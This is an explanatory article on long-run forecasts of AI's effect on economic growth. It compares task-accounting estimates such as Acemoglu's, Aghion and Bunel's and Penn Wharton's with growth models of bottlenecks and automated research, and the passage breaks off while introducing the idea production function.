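# Forecasting AI-driven growth over the long run: economic models and scenario forecasts

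## What a long-run growth forecast for AI claims

A long-run growth forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) estimates how much AI will increase the size or growth rate of an economy over ten years or more. Economists, investment banks, international bodies and people inside AI companies have published such forecasts. In the lowest, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and in the highest, the whole economy grows by 30 percent a year. The gap exists partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because their forecasts cover different quantities and periods.

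### Growth and compounding

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth is the percentage by which GDP rises from one year to the next, after adjusting for inflation. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the budget projections that Congress uses. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that US growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent a year.

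Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to a total that includes earlier growth. At a constant annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 33 |
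| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 706 |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a big difference to GDP if it lasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters about the US economy. The economists' central forecast is that growth stays at 2.5 percent, which would bring US GDP to $43.7 trillion in 2050. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect growth of 3.3 to 3.5 percent, which would bring it to $54.7 trillion.

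"Explosive growth" usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, which is how Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) defines it. For the world economy that is roughly 30 percent a year, the threshold that the research group Epoch AI uses in *AI and explosive growth redux*. "Superexponential growth" means that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Writers often conflate the two, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does, but steady growth of 30 percent a year is explosive and only exponential, because the rate doesn't rise. Growth can also be superexponential while still slow, as when the rate goes from 2.0 percent to 2.1 and then 2.2.

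### Total factor productivity

An economy can grow by using more labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) or by getting more out of what it already uses. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital, so TFP growth is the part of growth that extra inputs do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, builds its official figures on a model by the economist Robert Solow:

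Q = A × f(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. Nobody observes A directly, so statisticians measure the other three and attribute to A any growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. That remainder includes the effects of new technology, but also those of economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources from one use to another.

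Growth in US private business outside farming in 2025 ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 percent, depending on the measure. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (BLS, 2026) reports that output grew by 2.6 percent and combined inputs by 1.7 percent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.2 percent. TFP contributed 0.8 points of that, extra capital per hour 0.9 and a more skilled or experienced workforce 0.4. The rest of the growth in output came from a 0.4 percent rise in hours worked.

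Economists care most about the productivity figures because productivity growth limits how fast living standards can rise over the long run (Syverson 2026). Syverson also judges that the economy-wide data cannot yet establish whether AI is affecting productivity growth.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a level effect. Productivity grew faster while homes and factories were installing electric light, and this boost to growth faded once most of them had it, though output per hour stayed permanently higher. The published version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), contrasts such cases with general purpose technologies, which spread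 into many industries, and with inventions that improve the process of inventing.

In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) put illustrative numbers on both effects. Suppose AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the value the economy produces. Output then rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. If that gain is spread over ten years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, after which growth returns to its old rate. If cognitive workers also innovate faster, growth could stay higher, and they assume one extra point a year.

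If baseline productivity growth is 1.5 percent a year, output after twenty years is about 1.35 times its starting value with no AI effect, 1.59 times with the level effect alone, and 1.93 times with both the level effect and an extra percentage point of annual growth. After fifty years, the multiples are 2.1, 2.5 and 4.1. The level effect still adds 18 percent at that point, while the extra growth adds more than 60 percent.

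Over ten years the two effects can look identical, and most published forecasts stop there. One exception, cited by Karger and colleagues, comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. It projects that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by 3.7 percent by 2075. Two fifths of the gain by 2075 arrives in the first decade, which is the pattern of a level effect that is wearing off.

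### Predictions, conditional forecasts, projections and scenarios

Climate science has distinguished these terms for decades, and its definitions also work well for growth forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reserves "prediction" for an attempt to estimate what will actually happen (IPCC 2018). The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues made a prediction in this sense, that US growth would be 2.5 percent a year in 2045–2049, all things considered. If growth in those years turns out to be 4 percent, the prediction was 1.5 percentage points too low. A range is harder to score. The economists' pooled forecast for the five years to 2030 ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent, with a 10 percent chance of growth below that range and a 10 percent chance of growth above it. Growth should fall outside such a range one time in five, so a single miss proves little,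 and only a record of many forecasts can show whether the ranges were too narrow.

A conditional forecast gives an outcome on the assumption that some other event happens. The same economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent in 2045–2049 if AI progress by 2030 is "rapid", meaning that AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. This forecast can be tested only if rapid progress occurs. The economists gave that a 14 percent chance on average, which implies about an 86 percent chance that the forecast can never be tested. The forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from today's in other ways too. Official forecasts are also conditional. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so if Congress rewrites the tax code, part of any forecast error will be due to that change.

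A model projection is the result a model produces from a given set of inputs. It can be wrong because the calculation is faulty, because the actual inputs turn out differently, or because the equations leave out something important. Rerunning the model with the inputs that actually occurred can separate the last two causes. If the result is still far off, the equations are at fault. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast only when somebody labels it the most likely outcome. Readers often attach that label themselves. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and automation, produces growth of 30 percent a year under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

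A narrative scenario is a dated, causal story of how events could unfold. The IPCC asks that a scenario be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and adds that it "is not a forecast". It is therefore fair to criticize a scenario because its steps contradict one another or because no real government or company would act as described. It is a weak criticism that one particular event failed to happen, because a detailed story is almost certain to be false as a whole. Ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, have an 11 percent chance together. But if the writer offers the story as a best guess, a usage that IPCC (2007) notes in the climate literature, the dates count as predictions. Even then, if the events of a story set in 2027 happen in the same order in 2031, the story may still have been right about the causes despite its wrong dates.

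### Two ways of making a forecast

An economic modeller starts with equations for how output depends on labour, capital and technology, and often for how research produces new technology. The modeller then calibrates the equations by choosing parameter values that reproduce observed data, such as past growth or the share of income that goes to wages. With those values fixed, the modeller varies the parameters that describe AI and reports how the results change. Readers can see and alter each assumption. But the data come from an economy in which machines have never done most of the work of scientists and managers, so the modeller has to assume that relationships estimated from those data will still hold if machines do.

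A scenario writer starts with what AI systems will be able to do and by when, often judging from trends in computing power and test results. The writer then works out which companies and governments get the systems first, how their rivals respond, and what goes wrong. Scenarios can include wars, export bans and accidents, which few growth models do. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known example of a scenario. Economic growth, if it appears at all, is one consequence among several, and it seldom comes with the accounting an economist would want.

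Neither method consistently gives higher numbers. Some of the highest figures come from economic models, and others come from people in the AI industry who present no formal model. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several of the industry forecasts, including 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It also quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and interprets this as growth of 100 percent a year. His remark could also describe much slower growth, since two doublings in a decade would take about 15 percent a year.

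A growth forecast for AI, whatever its method, combines at least two claims, one about how capable AI systems will become and one about how far the economy will adopt them. Karger and colleagues call this a joint forecast. A single growth figure does not show which of the two claims it mainly depends on.

### The spread of published forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft compilation by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists the main estimates, fourteen in total. Each has a figure for "annual excess growth", the growth that AI adds to what would have happened anyway. The selection below includes estimates by Penn Wharton, Goldman Sachs and GATE, and by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It also includes estimates by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts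 Institute of Technology, and by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who model a transition to full automation.

| Forecast | Cunningham's figure, % a year | What the original measures | Place | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | TFP, at most 0.71% higher in total | United States | 10 years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP, 1.5% higher in total | United States | To 2035 |
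| IMF staff (2025) | 0.2 | Productivity, about 1% higher in total | Europe | 5 years |
| OECD staff (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | TFP growth | United States | 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Labour productivity growth | United States | 10 years after widespread adoption |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Growth rate of total output | Advanced economy | Full automation within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | 30 | Growth rate of world output | World | By 2035 |

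The last two rows don't fit the column's heading because they give total growth rates, while the rows above give only AI's addition. Subtracting the 2 or 3 points of ordinary growth hardly narrows the gap. Timing matters more, because Acemoglu's figure is an average over ten years and GATE's is a rate that growth reaches by a certain date. If growth rose in even steps from 3 percent in the first year to 30 percent in the tenth, output would grow to 4.5 times its starting level, compared with 13.8 times after ten full years at 30 percent.

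Labour productivity growth exceeds TFP growth by a fairly stable factor. When TFP rises, new equipment earns more, so firms buy more of it, and output per worker rises by more than TFP. In the simplest version of Solow's model, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and output per worker then grows at the TFP rate divided by (1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, the factor is 1.5. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use about that multiplier in the estimate that Cunningham summarises. The OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, and the labour productivity range is the fair comparison with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points.

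GDP depends on hours worked as well as productivity, so if AI pushes people out of work, GDP gains less than productivity does. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, the economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, which by itself would take about half a point a year off growth. Investment can have the opposite effect. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, based partly on Goldman Sachs's number. Its model then gave GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, which Cunningham's table records as 2.5 percent a year. Two forecasts that share a productivity assumption therefore appear a point apart.

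World output combines countries with different baseline growth, industries and access to AI, so 30 percent growth for the world doesn't imply any particular rate for the United States. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) nonetheless applies every forecast's growth rate, including GATE's, to US GDP, and discloses this in a note under its chart. The gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars in its headline depends on applying them all to US GDP.

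These forecasts all concern output as statisticians measure it, and the measurement is weakest where AI is used most. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek point out that national accounts sometimes value cognitive work by the labour that goes into it, so measured productivity in that work cannot rise. If an office produced twice as many reports with the same staff, it would add nothing to measured growth, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted the change would appear to be wrong.

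## Summing task-level savings over ten years

Most of the low forecasts come from one short calculation. The forecaster estimates what share of the economy's work AI will affect, multiplies it by the average saving on that work, and spreads the result over about ten years. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and say it is the main method in a group of studies whose estimates range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. Acemoglu did the calculation for AI in 2024, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model and staff of the OECD, the IMF and the European Central Bank (ECB) have since produced their own versions.

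### Hulten's theorem

The calculation relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the percentage saving on that activity, multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. Over all activities, the gains add up:

TFP gain ≈ Σ (activity's share of GDP × percentage fall in its unit cost)

With one average saving for all the affected work, this becomes:

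TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping costs an economy 1 percent of GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can do the same bookkeeping and have resources worth 0.1 percent of GDP left over. In an efficient economy, an extra dollar's worth of labour or capital produces about the same value everywhere, so where those resources go hardly matters. The gain in total productivity is also the same whether the software replaces bookkeepers or helps them work faster. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show that the split between replacing and helping workers drops out of the formula for this gain, although it still affects how workers and owners of capital divide it.

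The theorem is accurate only for small changes. In a paper Anthropic published through its institute, Korinek and colleagues compare the formula with their full model. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, firms use it in 40 percent of those cases, and it lowers unit cost by about 36 percent (0.45 in logarithms). Labour receives 60 percent of income. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3.2 percent, while the full model gives 2.9 percent. The full model's figure is lower because it assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As the AI-assisted work gets cheaper, it falls from 7.2 percent of all spending to about 5.8 percent, so further savings on it have a smaller effect. This error is far too small to explain why published forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

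### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu multiplies four numbers to estimate the TFP gain from AI over ten years. In the first version of his paper, from April 2024, the estimate is 0.71 percent.

Acemoglu estimates that about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do most of the work in them. Firms will not use AI for all of these tasks, because it sometimes costs more than it saves. To account for this, he uses a result from Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the costs of computer vision (software that interprets images) with its benefits to US firms and found that adoption would pay in 23 percent of the relevant tasks. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all exposed tasks, so in his estimate AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of tasks within the decade.

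The estimated saving on those tasks comes from two studies of people using AI tools at work. One found a gain of 40 percent in professional writing and the other a gain of 14 percent in customer service, for an average of 27 percent. This is a saving on labour, but tasks also need equipment, software and offices. If labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of an exposed task, a 27 percent saving on labour lowers the total cost by 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4 percent. Multiplying this by 0.046 gives 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, or 0.71 percent.

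Other figures for the same paper are in circulation. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the MIT Stone Center's online comparison of forecasts, lists a labour share of 53.5 percent for Acemoglu, which gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. The journal version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), uses the same method. Either way, the gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

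Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The two studies cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective record of good performance for a system to learn from. Allowing for these tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.55 percent in the April 2024 version. The Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes that version and warns readers not to mistake 0.71 percent over a decade for 0.71 points every year, which the post's author would find plausible.

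### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same four-part formula two months later and arrive at 0.68 points a year:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years

The table compares their inputs with those MIT Stone Center lists for Acemoglu. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the last column uses logarithms to show how much each one contributes to the gap between the two results.

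| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 100% |

Exposure is the largest cause of the gap, accounting for nearly half of it. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks people do in them. That study gives a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. They got much lower figures from studies based on tasks, including 18.5 percent for advanced economies. Their 60 percent is close to the top of the range they found, which ends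 at 68 percent.

Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study, and using it for a whole decade implies that AI gets no cheaper. They cite an estimate that the cost of computing has been falling by 22 percent a year. Svanberg and colleagues project that, at that pace, adoption would be profitable in about 50 percent of exposed tasks after ten years. Changing only this input in Acemoglu's first version raises his result from 0.7 to about 1.5 percent over the decade.

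The higher saving on labour comes from adding a third study, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, and from using the 25 percent gain that customer service workers reached after a few months. Acemoglu left out the programming study because it tested one narrowly defined task.

Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one set of preferred inputs. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest value they consider reasonable for every input, and 1.24 with the highest.

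They also estimate AI's effect from the history of earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher in 1921–1932, when factories were adopting electricity, than in 1899–1913. In the United States it was 0.8 points higher in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread, than in the decade before. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. Their estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth would mean about one point of labour productivity growth, which is within that range. But the historical estimate assumes that AI will be like two technologies chosen because they raised productivity.

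### Measuring exposure

Estimates of exposure can differ widely even when they are based on the same data. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton both use a classification of work tasks that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published as a working paper in 2023. It sorts tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could complete at high quality. Eloundou and colleagues also scored the groups in equal steps from 0 to 1 to ease comparison with other measures.

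*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), which sets out the Penn Wharton estimate, explains how this led to two different totals. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50 percent of the task. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half, so he excluded every task with that score, though the score was originally defined as 50 to 90 percent. Arnon includes these tasks and weights them by the midpoint of that range.

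| How much of the task AI could do | Original score | Acemoglu's weight | Penn Wharton's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exposed share of GDP** | **about 38%** | **about 20%** | **about 40%** |

Arnon's weights follow the original definitions more closely. Using them would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.4 percent over ten years, with the same assumptions about what AI can do.

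All of these figures are based on AI as it was in 2023. The people and language models that rated the tasks judged the systems of that time, so a task those systems could not do counts as unexposed for the whole forecast.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Arnon's September 2025 estimate for Penn Wharton keeps the 2023 classification and the 23 percent from computer vision, which together imply that AI will affect just under 10 percent of today's GDP. Arnon then assumes that the affected share rises to about 15 percent over two decades, and that the saving on labour grows from 25 to 40 percent over a longer period.

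He also adds a timetable for adoption, which Acemoglu's formula lacks. Earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing were used at work by 40 to 50 percent of workers ten years after the first mass-market product, and adoption then slowed. If AI follows a similar path, it adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The effect falls to around 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s as firms run out of profitable new uses. In the long run it is a little less than 0.04 points, and it persists because the industries that use AI most also have faster productivity growth and make up a growing share of the economy.

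OECD staff expect larger gains. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They assumed a cost saving of 30 percent and used a model of many industries that buy from one another, so that cheaper legal or software services also lower costs for manufacturers. In the model, industries that gain little from AI can also grow as a share of GDP, which holds back average productivity growth. Penn Wharton, by contrast, expects shifts between industries to raise growth slightly.

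The OECD range has since moved up. In spring 2025, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projected gains of 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50 percent less for other G7 countries, because their industries are less exposed to AI or slower to adopt it. By the end of that year, a newer version of the 2024 paper gave a range of 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?* by the economics blogger himaginary (2025).

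The ECB study, which Cunningham summarises, built its own exposure measure by having GPT-4 assess 16,937 tasks in 220 professions. Applying Acemoglu's framework to this measure, the study estimated a gain of about 0.3 points a year for the euro area, around four times his figure for the United States. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is closer to Acemoglu. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* reports that CBO expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade.

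Haskel has estimated AI's contribution without exposure data, using how much firms invest in software, research and data and how much such investment has added to growth in the past. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation* summarises his estimates as up to one percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The US figure is slightly above the top of the OECD's original range for labour productivity.

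### What a ten-year horizon leaves out

Task accounting can estimate the level effect of known AI tools, meaning how much more an economy would produce if firms used them wherever doing so was profitable. It covers savings on work people already do. Arnon notes that his version omits, among other things, new products, new kinds of work, changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation. Some of these could reduce the gain, since AI might also make products worse. Aghion and Bunel regard their estimate as a possible lower bound because it leaves out faster research. But they also warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs, which could keep new firms out and slow growth.

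The defence of the method is that most of these effects take more than ten years to appear. Factories needed about thirty years to reorganise around electric motors before productivity rose. New ideas take time too. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them. The IMF staff who applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe shortened the horizon to five years because the framework does not capture long-term transformation.

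Korinek and colleagues provide some support for this in the case of research. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical work in research remains a bottleneck and the gains build up over decades. They call their estimates of these effects a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways automation and research could speed each other up.

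The defence is much weaker for improvements in AI itself, which can change every input well within ten years. Korinek and colleagues show how much the inputs matter by putting three sets of assumptions about AI into the same framework. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of tasks, firms use it in 20 percent of cases, and TFP rises by 0.7 percent over six years. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of cases, each use saves much more, and TFP rises by 13.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the results don't establish which inputs are right. But they show that low forecasts depend on assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption as well as on Hulten's theorem.

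Still, savings of the size measured so far could not produce explosive growth in this framework. If AI affected every task and saved 27 percent of the labour in each, Acemoglu's formula would give a total gain of 15.4 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year for ten years. Growth of 30 percent a year would require far larger savings, or a process that the formula leaves out, such as machines that build more machines or do research to improve them.

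## Growth models with bottlenecks and automated research

Growth models can include two processes that task accounting leaves out, which are machines building more machines and machines doing research. In some of these models growth explodes within a decade, while in others it is hardly faster in fifty years than it is today. The difference depends mostly on how much the tasks people still do hold back the rest of the economy, and on whether the number of machine researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

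### Weak links

Economists usually represent bottlenecks with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". It combines the output of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, the economy uses about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output however much the economy produces of everything else. For example, more architectural drawings don't lead to more houses if there aren't enough bricklayers.

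The case σ = 0.5 is easy to work out because both exponents become −1. Divide all tasks into a group M, which machines will take over, and a group H, which stays as it is:

1/Y = a_M/Y_M + a_H/Y_H

Each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of GDP. If machines make the output of group M unlimited, the first term falls to zero, which removes a fraction s of the total, where s was the group's share of GDP. This leaves (1 − s)/Y, so output rises from Y to Y/(1 − s). Output rises by 2 percent if s is 2 percent, doubles if s is half, and rises tenfold if s is 90 percent.

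For any σ below 1 the multiplier is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of GDP with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The top two rows are examples from Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and they suppose that cognitive labour makes up a third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, even infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than 20 percent. At σ = 1, the same change would make output infinite.

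The formula holds the output of group H fixed, which is pessimistic because some of the people and equipment that used to do the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If all of them moved and were as productive as those already there, the multiplier at σ = 0.5 would be squared, and automating half the economy would quadruple output.

These are level effects, whereas long-run growth depends on whether the set of human tasks keeps shrinking. If 5 percent of the economy stays human forever, output can rise by a factor of 20 at σ = 0.5, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital alone produces output, including more capital, and growth accelerates for as long as the machines keep improving.

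Automation by itself need not make growth accelerate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed this in 2019 with a model that most later work builds on. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains the model's logic. When machines take over a task, workers move to the remaining tasks and do more of each. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output grows at a constant rate. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as a 2 percent annual rise in every worker's productivity. A long history of automation is therefore compatible with the steady growth of rich countries. For growth to speed up, the rate of automation has to rise or the human tasks have to run out.

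The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good, at least for the past. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ because firms could also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. The history of computing also suggests that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have grown.

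### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to estimate how much of past US growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

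The baseline includes human improvement at given tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

Jones and Tonetti take most of their numbers from official accounts. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP growth averaged 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income. No official series records which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. They instructed it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, and machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

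They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks that take more labour than average. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. With σ at 0.3, the baseline is then at most −0.1 percent a year, and machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Almost all TFP growth since 1950 would therefore have come from using fast-improving machines.

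To find out how much the spread of machines to new tasks mattered, they simulate history with the set of automated tasks fixed as it was in 1950. Machines and people keep improving at the measured rates, but machines do only the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent. TFP growth falls by at least 87 percent, though the loss is smaller in some industries, such as farming, at 28 percent.

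The 87 percent figure depends heavily on two uncertain inputs, σ and the automation rate. With σ at 0.1 the figure falls to 57 percent, and at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that everything else combined reduced productivity. The automation rate matters even more. If ChatGPT's estimate of it is twice the true rate, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no result for lost growth in that case. They call the paper (version 0.4, from March 2026) preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times to estimate its error. Repetition will show whether ChatGPT is inconsistent, but detecting a bias that appears every time would require an independent record of past automation.

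### Two simulations of future growth

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automation makes research cheaper, and research speeds up automation.

One simulation continues the pattern of US private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2.0 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can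 have infinite income, so the simulation is useful only for the years before then. In those years, growth takes more than a decade to reach 10 percent, even with machines improving this fast.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly economic growth feeds back into itself. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate:

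long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the other simulation. With population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. The second simulation is known for its modest growth of 2.5 percent in 2075, but growth is that low because the transition to 19 percent is extremely slow.

The data cannot show on which side of 1 the slow simulation belongs. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that connects Φ to measured quantities:

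Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / GDP growth = (0.5 + 1.7 / 0.7) / 3 = 0.98

If machines took over 1.8 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7, Φ would be 1.02. If σ were 0.5 and the other inputs stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3. The economy's distant future in this model therefore depends on a tenth of a percentage point in ChatGPT's estimate, though the next several decades hardly depend on it. Jones and Tonetti run the slow simulation three ways, with humans keeping 3 percent of tasks forever, with the human share shrinking towards zero, and with machines eventually doing everything. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

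### Machine researchers and diminishing returns

Jones and Tonetti let research improve only as fast as the economy automates in general. Other models examine what happens if AI takes over research sooner. Most are models of semi-endogenous growth, in which research drives growth and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Trammell and Korinek write the idea production function as:

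g = c × L^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

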